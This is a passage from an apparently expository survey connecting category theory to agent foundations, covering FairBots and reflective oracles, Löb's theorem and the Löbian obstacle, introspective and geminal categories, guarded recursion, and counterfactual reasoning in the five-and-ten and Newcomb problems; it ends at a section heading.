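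A reflective oracle's answers about F and G determine the outcome, but different reflective oracles give different outcomes. Even under a single oracle, two FairBots can behave differently. Let F′ be a third FairBot. The two rules allow an oracle for which F and G always defect against each other while F′ and G always cooperate. F and F′ obey the same equation, but replacing one with the other changes the result, so the equation that defines a FairBot is not enough to predict how the whole system behaves. If we instead black-box F by its actual probabilities, we have already used the oracle, which fixes those probabilities for all programs together.

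A modeller can instead keep all the solutions. FairBot is then the relation *x* = *y*, UnfairBot is *x* = 1 − *y*, and joining two agents means intersecting their relations. This is properly compositional. It gives the single outcome ½ for FairBot against UnfairBot and the whole interval for two FairBots. To predict a single outcome for two FairBots, the modeller must add a rule for choosing from the interval, much as game theorists must when a game has several equilibria.

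No continuous rule of this kind can work for all continuous agents. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability *x* + *t*, cut off at 0 and 1, where *x* is Bob's probability of cooperating and *t* is a setting on her box. Bob is a FairBot. Alice's response varies continuously with *t* and *x*, and Bob's varies continuously with hers. But when the two are joined, both always cooperate if *t* is positive and both always defect if *t* is negative, so the outcome is not a continuous function of *t*. A category of continuous functions on cubes therefore has no feedback operation that takes a loop with a setting and returns a value at which the loop is consistent. Every such loop has a consistent value for each setting, but for some loops, including this one, no arrow in the category selects one.

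The same argument applies to Bauer and Hanson's topos, where every function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. No function in the topos takes *t* to a fixed point of Alice and Bob's loop, because such a function would have a jump, and the topos has no functions with jumps. Programs with a reflective oracle can find a fixed point when they are given a description of *t*, but two descriptions of *t* = 0 may lead to different fixed points, as the programs F and F′ did. In each setting, all the loops can have consistent values, but we cannot in general compute these values from the behaviour of the parts alone.

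If each FairBot instead copies the probability that the other used one step earlier, the pair forms an ordinary composite of two Moore machines, and their starting states determine everything that follows. Two FairBots that start at 0.3 stay at 0.3. FairBot and UnfairBot, both starting at 0, repeat a four-step cycle and never settle at ½, although each cooperates half the time. The parts determine the outcome here because the modeller has already made the choice by setting their starting states. Agents that read each other's programs before their first move have no earlier step to copy. Two copies of DupocBot face a similar circularity, which a proof resolves.

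## Systems that contain a description of themselves: Löb's theorem in categories

DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that the proofs exist, even though each seems to need the other's conclusion. The theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own proofs. Category theorists have recently derived it from a simple structure, a category that contains a description of itself.

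### Provability and truth

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. Numbers can encode sentences and proofs, so arithmetic can express the statement that a sentence P has a proof in PA. Logicians write this statement as □P. Löb's theorem is:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves, even though people who accept PA believe that whatever it proves is true. Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ states that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

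The proof uses three properties of □:

- (D1) If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- (D2) PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- (D3) PA proves □P → □□P.

It also needs a sentence X that refers to its own code, which exists for the same reason that a program can obtain its own text. Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. X ↔ □(X → P), by the choice of X.
2. X → □X, because X amounts to the provability of something, and by D3 that provability is itself provable.
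3. X → □P, from lines 1 and 2 with D2.
4. X → P, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. □(X → P), from line 4 with D1.
6. X, from lines 1 and 5.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a theory T, such as PA, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent cannot foresee the successor's actions, so it would like to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. This requires T to prove □S(*b*) → S(*b*) for each action *b*, where S(*b*) states that *b* is safe and □ means "provable in T". By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves S(*b*). The agent can therefore approve the successor in advance only for actions that it could have proved safe itself, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

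Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, known as the *Löbian obstacle*, in 2013. It also applies to an agent that wants to rely on its own future proofs. An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, if the agent uses PA plus the axiom □P → P for every P, it can trust a successor that uses PA. But that successor cannot trust another one that uses PA, so each generation has to reason in a weaker theory than the last.

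An agent *tiles* if it builds similar or better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that the obstacle arises when trust requires a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle, and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. This changes what counts as trust, since such an agent can expect its successor to do well without proving each of the successor's conclusions.

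### Cooperation by proof

The theorem also has a constructive use. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a FairBot that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. This FairBot differs from the one in the previous section, which copied a probability.

Let F and G be two FairBots with different program texts. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, and B the statement that G cooperates with F. PA proves each of these lines:

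1. □B → A, by F's rule.
2. □A → B, by G's rule.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both cooperate despite their different texts, and Barász and colleagues note that they need not use the same formal system. No opponent can exploit a FairBot as long as PA is sound, because a FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This FairBot is not an ordinary program, since no program can determine in general that a proof does not exist. DupocBot is the version with a limit on proof length, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* supplies the bounded theorem it needs. According to *Math for AI safety*, Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check a proof of this kind of cooperation.

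FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3. *PrudentBot* defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It needs PA+1 to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

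### A category inside a category

These arguments concern one theory and a particular way of encoding its sentences as numbers. Category theorists have looked for the structure underlying them, starting with the idea of an *internal category*. An ordinary category has a set of objects, a set of arrows, and functions that give sources, targets, identities and composites. To put a category C inside another category B, we replace the two sets with objects C_ob and C_mor of B and the functions with arrows of B, keeping the same laws. C's composition acts on an object of composable pairs. To form this object, B needs *finite limits*, which include products and, for any two arrows from X to Y, the part of X on which they agree.

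In 1973 André Joyal used internal categories to explain Gödel's second theorem. He represented a theory as a category B, and a theory formalised within it as a category C internal to B. Joyal's *arithmetic universes* are categories with enough structure to build such internal categories, including lists and well-behaved unions and quotients. The simplest arithmetic universe contains a copy of itself. Joyal never published this work, but *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (Ikeda, 2026) cites a 2020 reconstruction by Joost van Dijk and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel.

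A much smaller set of assumptions turns out to be enough. Ramesh (2023), in *Introspective Theories and Geminal Categories*, defines an *introspective theory* as consisting of:

- a category T with finite limits
- a category C inside T, also with finite limits
- a functor S that sends every object and arrow of T to an object or arrow of C and preserves finite limits
- for each object *t* of T, an arrow N from *t* to □*t*, chosen compatibly with all the arrows of T

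Here □*t* is the object of T whose elements are the C-arrows from 1 to S(*t*). We can think of S(*t*) as the description of *t*, and of □*t* as the collection of descriptions of elements of *t*. N sends each element to its description.

Ramesh's main example starts from the theory of finite sets, which can interpret PA and be interpreted in it. The objects of T are, roughly, collections of finite sets that a computer program could list. Its arrows are functions between these collections whose values a program could list, and two arrows are equal if the theory proves that they agree. We get C by formalising this construction inside the theory and dropping the restriction to what a program could list. The objects of C are the texts of definitions. For example, N sends the set {∅, {∅}} to the expression that names it.

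A statement is an object with at most one element. For a statement *t*, □*t* is the statement that *t* has a proof, and N gives *t* → □*t*. This implication holds for every statement in T because some computation establishes any such statement that is true, and the record of that computation can serve as a proof. The implication fails for many statements that C describes. For example, a program may run forever even though the theory cannot prove that it does, so Ramesh warns that the category of all definable sets, together with its internal copy, is not an introspective theory.

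### Deriving the theorem

No part of this definition mentions Löb's theorem. Ramesh nevertheless proves that in every introspective theory, for every object A and arrow *f*: □A → A, there is exactly one element *a* of A such that

*a* = *f*(⌜*a*⌝)

where ⌜*a*⌝ is the description of *a*. If A is a statement, having an element means being provable, so the result reduces to Löb's theorem. If A is something larger, such as the natural numbers, it gives a definition that can use its own text.

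Ramesh's proof uses the diagonal argument twice, and Ikeda has simplified it. The first step looks for an object B whose elements are codes for arrows from B to A:

B ≅ □(B → A)

This is the counterpart of the sentence X above. To find B, the proof applies the diagonal argument to the collection of all objects. The argument requires an object Y and a table in which every family of objects indexed by Y appears as a row labelled by an element of Y. An arrow into Y represents such a family, because it groups the elements of its source by where they land in Y. If Y is C_mor, the object of codes for arrows, then a code for an arrow into Y is an element of Y, so the table exists.

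In the second step, each element *b* of B is a code for an arrow from B to A. Given *b*, the arrow *h*: B → A first applies the arrow that *b* encodes to the code of *b* itself, which yields a code for an element of A, and then applies *f* to that code. Since *h* is an arrow from B to A, it has a code *b*₀ in B. If *a* = *h*(*b*₀), then the definition of *h* gives *a* = *f*(⌜*a*⌝).

This is Lawvere's argument, except that *f* acts on a description of the answer instead of the answer itself. Suppose T had an arrow from □{C, D} to {C, D} that sent each description to the move it described. Composing it with the swap of C and D would give an *f* for which *a* is its own opposite, so no such arrow exists in a consistent theory. Some descriptions specify a move that can't be determined within the theory, such as "cooperate if PA is consistent, and otherwise defect".

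For the same reason, a category cannot contain itself outright. Andrew Pitts and Paul Taylor proved in 1989 that if a category with finite limits contains an internal category that lists all its own families of objects, then the category is trivial, with all its objects isomorphic. Ramesh obtains this result as the special case in which the description □A of an object A is just A itself. Löb's theorem would then give a fixed point to every arrow from any object to itself.

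Ikeda reorganises the theory around *code structures*. These live on a *fibration*, which assigns to each type A a category of predicates over A, and lets us substitute along arrows between types. A code structure provides:

- for each type A, an object of codes for the predicates over A, with a code for every predicate
- codes for the arrows between types
- an operation that takes the codes of a predicate and an arrow and returns the code of the predicate after substitution
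- an operation that takes the code of a predicate and returns a code of that code

Ikeda proves one fixed-point theorem for these structures. If a suitable type has enough room for codes of its own predicates, then for every property P of codes of sentences there is a sentence X equivalent to P(⌜X⌝). Special cases include the existence of self-referring sentences in arithmetic and a version of Kleene's theorem. The codes need not be numbers, and there may be uncountably many of them. Ramesh likewise gives an introspective theory with uncountable and uncomputable data, so Löb's theorem is not essentially about computability.

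A *geminal category*, another of Ramesh's notions, consists of a category B, an internal category C, a functor from B into C that describes B, and an internal functor that does the same for C, with conditions that make the two compatible. Ramesh proves that C is then a geminal category inside B, so it contains its own internal copy, which contains another, and so on without end. The category of all definable finite sets has this form. Ikeda's main new result is that every geminal category has an arrow

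□(□A → A) → □A

where □(□A → A) stands for the object of codes for arrows from □A to A. This is the *Gödel–Löb axiom*, the internal version of Löb's theorem. A description of an argument from □A to A can be turned into a description of an element of A, all inside the category.

### Self-reference one step later

Programmers met the same pattern in *guarded recursion*, a way of defining data in terms of itself, as long as the definition uses the data only one step later. In the standard model, an object A is a sequence of sets A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. A(*n*) contains what can be known at stage *n*, and a map from each set to the one before it forgets the newest information. The object "later A", written ▷A, delays A by one stage:

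(▷A)(0) has a single element, and (▷A)(*n* + 1) = A(*n*)

An arrow from A to ▷A forgets the newest information. Guarded recursion provides an arrow

(▷A → A) → A

which takes a function *g* and returns the only *a* such that *a* = *g*(later *a*). It works because *g* computes stage *n* + 1 of *a* from stage *n*, and stage 0 from nothing.

For example, let A be the streams of moves, where stage *n* contains the first *n* + 1 moves. Let *g* swap C and D throughout the stream it receives, then put a C in front. At stage 0 the result is C. At stage 1, *g* swaps this C to D and puts a new C in front, which gives C, D. At stage 2, it swaps C, D to get D, C and puts a C in front, which gives C, D, C. The stream alternates forever. Without the delay we would need a move that equals its own opposite.

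Guarded recursion works for types as well as for their elements, and this gives a set of agents that Lawvere's theorem would otherwise rule out. Let an agent respond to each opponent with a stream of moves, and let X be an object of agents with

X ≅ (▷X → streams of moves)

At stage 0 an agent is only its first move, so there are 2 agents. At stage 1 its second move may depend on the opponent's stage 0 description, which gives 2 × 2² = 8 agents. At stage 2 there are 8 × 2⁸ = 2048. Exactly one agent implements each policy of this kind. One agent opens with C and then plays the opposite of each move its opponent makes against its own copy, delayed by one step. When this agent meets its own copy, it plays C, D, C, D and so on, the stream we have just computed. Another opens with C and afterwards cooperates only while the opponent's description matches its own, much like CliqueBot. However, no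 agent can use its opponent's full description at any finite stage.

Ramesh shows that if we limit the sizes of the sets, this model is an introspective theory in which □ is ▷, so guarded recursion and Löb's theorem are two cases of one theorem. But the two cases are not interchangeable. The arrow (▷A → A) → A corresponds to what Ikeda calls the *strong* Gödel–Löb axiom, (□A → A) → A. This axiom is false for provability in PA, because when A is ⊥, it means that the consistency of PA implies a contradiction. Provability satisfies the weaker axiom □(□A → A) → □A.

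Another of Ramesh's examples also has stages, but □P is true at a stage when P is true at every earlier stage. In this model, we can work out stage by stage how agents that reason about proofs behave. For example, suppose FairBot, F, plays against an UnfairBot, U, that cooperates unless PA proves that F cooperates with U. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □ statement is true there.

| Stage | F cooperates (□U) | U cooperates (not □F) |
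|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 and later | no | yes |

If a statement is built only from □ and the logical connectives, the value it settles on is its truth value in arithmetic, by a standard result in provability logic. So F defects and U cooperates. F fails to match its opponent because U's cooperation is true but not provable in PA.

In the previous section, the rules of two FairBots left their probability of cooperation open, and the modeller or an oracle had to choose it. Rules in which each agent refers to the others only under a □ have exactly one solution, so the parts determine the outcome for agents that consult only proofs. An engineer can also replace one part with another that is written differently, as long as PA can prove that the two behave alike. FairBot, for example, treats two such opponents the same way. This requirement is stricter than having the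 same behaviour and looser than having the same text.

### Beliefs that predict their own updates

Introspective theories have no inputs, outputs or changing states. *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023) applies the diagonal argument to processes that have all three. A process *q* in state *x*, given input *a*, moves to the state *q*′(*x*, *a*) and produces the output *q*″(*x*, *a*). A belief is an element of a universal language L, whose interpreter resembles the evaluator of Pavlovic's monoidal computer. Given an input, a belief predicts an output and determines the next belief.

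Their first result covers worlds that respond to what someone believes about them. Let *t*(ℓ, *x*, *a*) be the output given belief ℓ, state *x* and input *a*. For every *t*, each state has a *self-confirming* belief, whose prediction equals the output that *t* produces when someone holds it. One of their examples is the prophecy that Macbeth will be king, which leads him to kill the king.

The theorem guarantees a belief that events will not contradict, but that belief may be empty. It therefore does not conflict with Demski and Garrabrant's example of a road whose builders make every map of it wrong. If L is a programming language, the self-confirming belief about such a road is a program that runs forever without predicting anything.

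Their second result concerns updating. For every process *q* there is a way of assigning a belief ⟦*q*⟧(*x*) to each state *x* such that

- its predicted output on input *a* is *q*″(*x*, *a*)
- its next belief is ⟦*q*⟧(*q*′(*x*, *a*))

So the belief about the present state already contains every update that future inputs will require, and no observation will conflict with it. Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such beliefs testable but unfalsifiable, and suggest that "bots and other automated learners are likely to converge" to them.

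The theorems don't support this forecast. In the second theorem, the belief is unfalsifiable because it correctly predicts the outputs of *q*, and correct predictions are not a sign of delusion. A belief could stay false only if it concerned something the outputs never reveal or influenced the process it describes. Neither theorem shows that a learner would find such a belief. Pavlovic and Pavlovic also postulate a universal language in their category of theories and models rather than constructing one, and they acknowledge testing their constructions only on toy examples.

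Even so, their beliefs include a self-model that covers its own changes, which the agents in the earlier sections mostly lacked. A buyer of widgets with such a belief could predict which supplier it would connect to after each possible delivery. But the belief describes a process that somebody has already fully specified, and the buyer has no goal that would make it prefer one prediction to another.

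### Reasoning about one's own composition

An introspective theory can represent how it is put together. Suppose T contains the factory's press and paint booth as arrows. Then C contains their descriptions, S(press) and S(paint), and since S is a functor,

S(press · paint) = S(press) · S(paint)

The composition on the right belongs to C and is itself an arrow of T, so T can prove general facts about it, for instance that composing three processes gives the same result however they are grouped. Waites's agent lacked a wire carrying information about the box that compressed its memory. In an introspective theory, every process that is an arrow of T has a description inside T, and a description of a composite process can be computed from the descriptions of its parts.

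A system can't in general turn its descriptions back into the things they describe. Ramesh notes that, by Gödel's second theorem, the simplest category with enough structure for ordinary set-like mathematics and the natural numbers has no structure-preserving functor from its internal copy back to the category itself. Such a functor would be a proof, inside the system, that the system's own theorems are true. In a monoidal computer every description can be run, but some runs never finish. An arrow □A → A for every A would be an evaluator that always finishes, and by Löb's theorem every A, including the false statements, would then have an element.

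An agent built on such a theory would run into the Löbian obstacle. If it proved that a new paint booth did the same job as the old one, it could act on that proof. But it could not prove in advance that all its future proofs about replacement parts would be correct, so it could not approve a general policy of installing whatever part it later proved equivalent.

No such agent appears in this work. The theories have no actions, goals or environment, and T and C stay fixed, so nothing corresponds to an agent that rewires itself and then needs a new description. Ikeda's plans for the theory cover type systems, programs that manipulate programs, and richer logics of provability, but not agents. The agents described above with guarded recursion, which respond to earlier stages of one another, show one way to connect the two subjects, but they too only follow policies. To give them goals, a theorist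 would have to define what an agent expects to gain from a move other than the one its policy specifies.

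## Counterfactuals about one's own choice

To compare its options, a deterministic agent needs logical counterfactuals about its own output. These cause trouble even in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

### How an agent can take the five

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs. A is the agent, which takes no input and returns 5 or 10. U is the universe, which runs A and returns the number of dollars the agent gets, so it returns whatever A returns. A has access to the code of both programs, and it spends a long, fixed time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

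(A = 5 → U = *x*) and (A = 10 → U = *y*)

where *x* and *y* are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten.

Now let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

1. Suppose P has a proof that A has time to find.
2. Then A finds a sentence with *x* greater than *y*, so it returns 5.
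3. U returns what A returns, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. A = 10 is false. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false condition is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's theory can prove this, because the steps so far use only the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P.

If A searches long enough, it finds this proof and takes the five. What it has proved is true, but the second half of P is true only because A does not take the ten, and A treats it as a forecast of what taking the ten would bring. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More time to think does not help, since a longer search is what lets the agent find the proof.

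The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both bills. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the code of U. In a more complicated universe, the proof of the true payoffs may not be shorter than a spurious one.

Garrabrant discusses two other repairs in the comments under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it will take one bill takes the other. If its proofs are sound, it can never prove which bill it will take, so it cannot prove a conditional by refuting the condition. Garrabrant warns that the rule needs a prover that draws every consequence of what it proves. Otherwise the agent might prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five", and the Löbian argument could still work.

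A commenter proposed the other repair, in which the agent takes each bill with at least a tiny probability. Garrabrant replied that this gives the agent a causal counterfactual, because a private random deviation that affects nothing else is like someone reaching in and changing what the agent does. He then gave an example in which the same problem arises through a copy of the agent, even though the agent ignores proofs about its own action. Suppose two agents with the same code face the same choice, and both get nothing if they take different bills. Let *p* be the probability of taking the ten. An agent can prove that its twin acts as it does, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5*p*. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the five, which makes the payoff 5 − 5*p*. The second proof succeeds if the agent takes the five whenever its proofs conflict.

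### Cutting out a box

An outside observer of the two programs can replace A with the constant 10 and run U, which returns 10. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, turn this kind of replacement into an operation on diagrams. They take a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and build from it a category of string diagrams with one box for each variable. A box's inputs are the variable's direct causes, and wires can be copied or discarded. This category contains only the causal structure. A functor from it to the category of stochastic matrices (tables of conditional probabilities) supplies the numbers.

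For each variable X, a functor cut_X from the category of diagrams to itself replaces the box for X with one that discards its inputs and outputs a uniformly random value, leaving every other box unchanged. This models a randomised trial. Replacing the box with a fixed value instead models a choice. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) covers this and more general interventions. Learning the value of X after the cut gives the same predictions about its effects as fixing X at that value, because nothing influences X after the cut and so its value is informative only about its effects.

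Jacobs and colleagues illustrate surgery with invented data in which 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. An unobserved factor may cause both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. After surgery on smoking, the figures are 54% and 25%, so some of the correlation in this example comes from the unobserved factor.

They calculate these figures without a trial by taking the box from smoking to tar out of the diagram. This leaves a *comb*, a process with a hole in it. A comb's outputs before the hole cannot depend on its inputs after the hole. A comb is a good formal counterpart of Demski and Garrabrant's world with an agent-shaped hole, since any agent with the right inputs and outputs can fill the hole.

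In the five-and-ten problem, supposing that A returns 10 causes no contradiction after surgery, because the modeller has removed A's code from the diagram. Each box is a separate assumption, so the modeller can delete one and keep the rest. In arithmetic, however, that A returns 5 follows from the same axioms that govern addition and every other program, so the modeller can't drop a single axiom to leave A's output undetermined and the rest of arithmetic unchanged.

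Surgery also requires a box that represents the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate model of a physical agent contains transistors or neurons, with no basic part labelled "the action". A modeller can draw a boundary around some of these parts and treat them as a box, but may lose relevant facts. For example, an agent may overheat if one of its options takes more computation, and a box that only outputs the chosen action omits the heat.

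### Conditioning as a constraint

The main alternative to surgery is to condition on the action. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. Di Lavore and Román (2023) provide string diagrams for such calculations in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*.

A *Markov category* is a category of random processes in which wires can be copied and discarded, and running a process and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. This rule means that no process can fail, so a diagram cannot exclude cases that violate a condition. *Partial Markov categories* drop the rule and allow failure. In the standard example, a process's output probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of failure. A *discrete* partial Markov category also has a comparator,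 which takes two values, passes one on if they are equal, and otherwise fails. To condition on an action, the modeller compares the agent's output with that action and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Rescaling breaks down for actions that the agent certainly will not take. Demski and Garrabrant note that the usual formula for conditional probability then gives 0/0. In Di Lavore and Román's definition, rescaling a process *f* means finding a process *g* such that

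*f*(*y*) = *g*(*y*) × *m*

where *m* is the total probability that remains. They prove that a suitable *g* always exists. If *m* is positive, *g* is unique. If *m* is 0, then *f*(*y*) is 0 for every *y*, the equation reduces to 0 = 0, and any *g* satisfies it, including one on which the ten-dollar bill brings nothing. The proof-based agent had the same problem, since any conclusion follows from a condition it has refuted.

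A modeller can avoid conditioning on an action with probability zero by giving every action some positive probability, as Di Lavore and Román do in the program they supply. But the reason an agent would take a rare action can then distort the action's estimated value. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes that action, its hardware is damaged and it should pay for repairs, so the action may look worse than it is.

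### Newcomb's problem

The two methods give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

| | predictor expected one box | predictor expected two |
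|---|---|---|
| agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Di Lavore and Román's program, the action and the prediction are separate random choices, each with probability ½ for either option, and a comparator keeps only the cases in which they match. Their predictor is therefore always right. For a predictor that is right 99 times in 100, we can replace the comparator with a box that lets matching pairs through with probability 0.99 and other pairs with probability 0.01. Conditioning on each action then gives these expected payoffs:

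one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent takes one box. With these prizes, it would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

For surgery, we need a causal diagram. Suppose the agent's disposition influences both its choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Cutting out the choice leaves the prediction alone. If *q* is the probability that the opaque box is full, the payoffs are

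one box: *q* × $1,000,000

two boxes: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

One of the three rules of Judea Pearl's *do-calculus*, which Mahadevan (2025) restates in *Intuitionistic j-Do-Calculus in Topos Causal Models*, gives a condition under which conditioning and surgery agree. In its simplest form, the condition is that the choice and the payoff are independent once we delete all arrows leading out of the choice. In Newcomb's problem they remain dependent, because the disposition still connects them.

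Soares and Fallenstein argue that each method leads to bad decisions. Against conditioning, they imagine an investing agent that has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million to a scandal at a company. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, writes a letter demanding $100 million. The researcher sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Given the letter, paying means that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. Surgery on the payment correctly tells the agent to refuse.

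Soares and Fallenstein argue against surgery by imagining a researcher who releases a destructive computer virus only after predicting that the agent will pay to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying causes a smaller loss than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher releases the virus because they predict this. A causal agent also defects against its exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Soares and Fallenstein attribute this failure to a logical link between the copies' moves, neither of which causes the other.

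### Cutting two boxes at once

Now suppose the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of the agent. The agent's program then appears twice in the diagram, once inside the predictor and once in front of the prizes. The modeller can cut out either box or both:

| What the modeller replaces | Set to "one box" | Set to "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| only the agent's box, if the program in fact takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
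| only the agent's box, if the program in fact takes two | $0 | $1,000 |
| both boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor reverses the simulation's answer one time in 100, surgery on both copies of the agent's program gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as conditioning. But the success rate alone does not determine the surgery, because a predictor could be equally accurate by studying the agent's childhood, and then there would be no second copy of the program to cut.

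String diagrams can express all these surgeries precisely. In Jacobs and colleagues' category, each variable has its own box, so the choice and the simulation are different boxes and a cut affects only one. In a larger category, the modeller can draw the same box in both places. A functor sends every occurrence of a box to the same replacement, so a functor that cuts one occurrence cuts both. The replacement has to be a fixed value here, because two uniformly random values would be independent and the simulation would match the agent only half the time.

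The modeller therefore chooses which surgery to perform by deciding whether the two boxes are the same. One would naturally look for a general criterion for when two boxes are the same.

Equality of functions is one candidate criterion, since black-boxing preserves it. But as a function, a program without input is just the value it returns. If the agent returns 1 for "one box", it is the same function as a program that returns the remainder when 7 is divided by 2. Supposing that the agent returns 0 would then mean supposing that 7 is even. The criterion also misses connections that matter. A simulation that writes 0 wherever the agent writes 1 computes a different function, but the prediction depends on the agent's program just as closely.

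Identity of code is both too strict and too lax a test for whether two runs are the same computation. If the predictor translated the agent's program into another language before running it, the surgery would not change the translated copy, and the agent would go back to taking two boxes. The same text may also behave differently in two interpreters, so surgery that treats both runs as one computation would link unrelated outputs.

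A compromise is to count two programs as the same if some theory, such as Peano arithmetic, proves that they return the same value. But Peano arithmetic can prove the output of every program that takes no input and halts, so it proves that any two such programs with the same output agree. This brings back the problem with the number 7. Limiting the length of the proofs would exclude some of these pairs, but what the agent should do would then depend on the limit chosen.

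If the predictor has copied the agent's code, the modeller can instead put the code on a wire, copy the wire and run each copy, as in Pavlovic's diagrams. Replacing the code before it is copied changes both the agent and the simulation. The agent could have had different code, so this supposition is not logically false. But changing the code is slightly different from changing only the choice, because a predictor may respond to features of the new code other than its output. This method also does not help if the predictor independently wrote an equivalent program.

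A string diagram can record somebody's answer to a logical counterfactual and calculate the consequences, but it cannot supply the answer. Ordinary causal models also start with assumptions, as a defender of the diagrams can point out. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that these models take their variables as given and do not explain how to find them. Such assumptions are often harmless, and there may be little dispute about an exact copy of a file. But a randomised trial can test an assumption about what causes cancer, whereas no trial can make a fixed program return a different value on the same input. An experimenter can run a different program, but then has to decide how closely it resembles the first.

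### Functional decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* in 2017. A functional agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would be best if every process computing that function returned it. The agent takes one box when the predictor simulates it, cooperates with its exact copy, and refuses both of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailers. In a diagram, the function is a box wired to everything that depends on its output, and surgery replaces the box's value.

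This adds a rule about where to cut, but the modeller still has to know which wires leave the function's box. If the function actually returns 1 and we set its output to 0, nearly equivalent functions and theorems about its output might also have to change. Yudkowsky and Soares do not have a general method for deciding which of these must change, so functional decision theory uses logically false suppositions without a full theory of what follows from them.

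Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) goes further towards deriving the connections. Her agents have joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of programs. These beliefs can cover outputs that the programs don't actually produce, so an agent can represent its own program returning something else. Its beliefs are roughly a set of probability distributions, and it plans for the worst one. An operation called the *bridge transform* uses these beliefs to determine which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, a computation counts as running if the physical state depends on its output.

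In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box can therefore depend on the output of the agent's program without a modeller marking a second box as a copy. But this dependence comes from the agent's hypotheses about how programs and the physical world are related. Those hypotheses also determine what other programs would return if the agent's own output were different, and they come from the agent's prior and what it has learned. Kosoy's theory gives a logically false supposition a definite place in the agent's beliefs, but much of what follows from the supposition still depends on the prior. The theory also restricts what agents can want, because no agent may count it as a loss when an additional computation runs.

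### False suppositions in a topos

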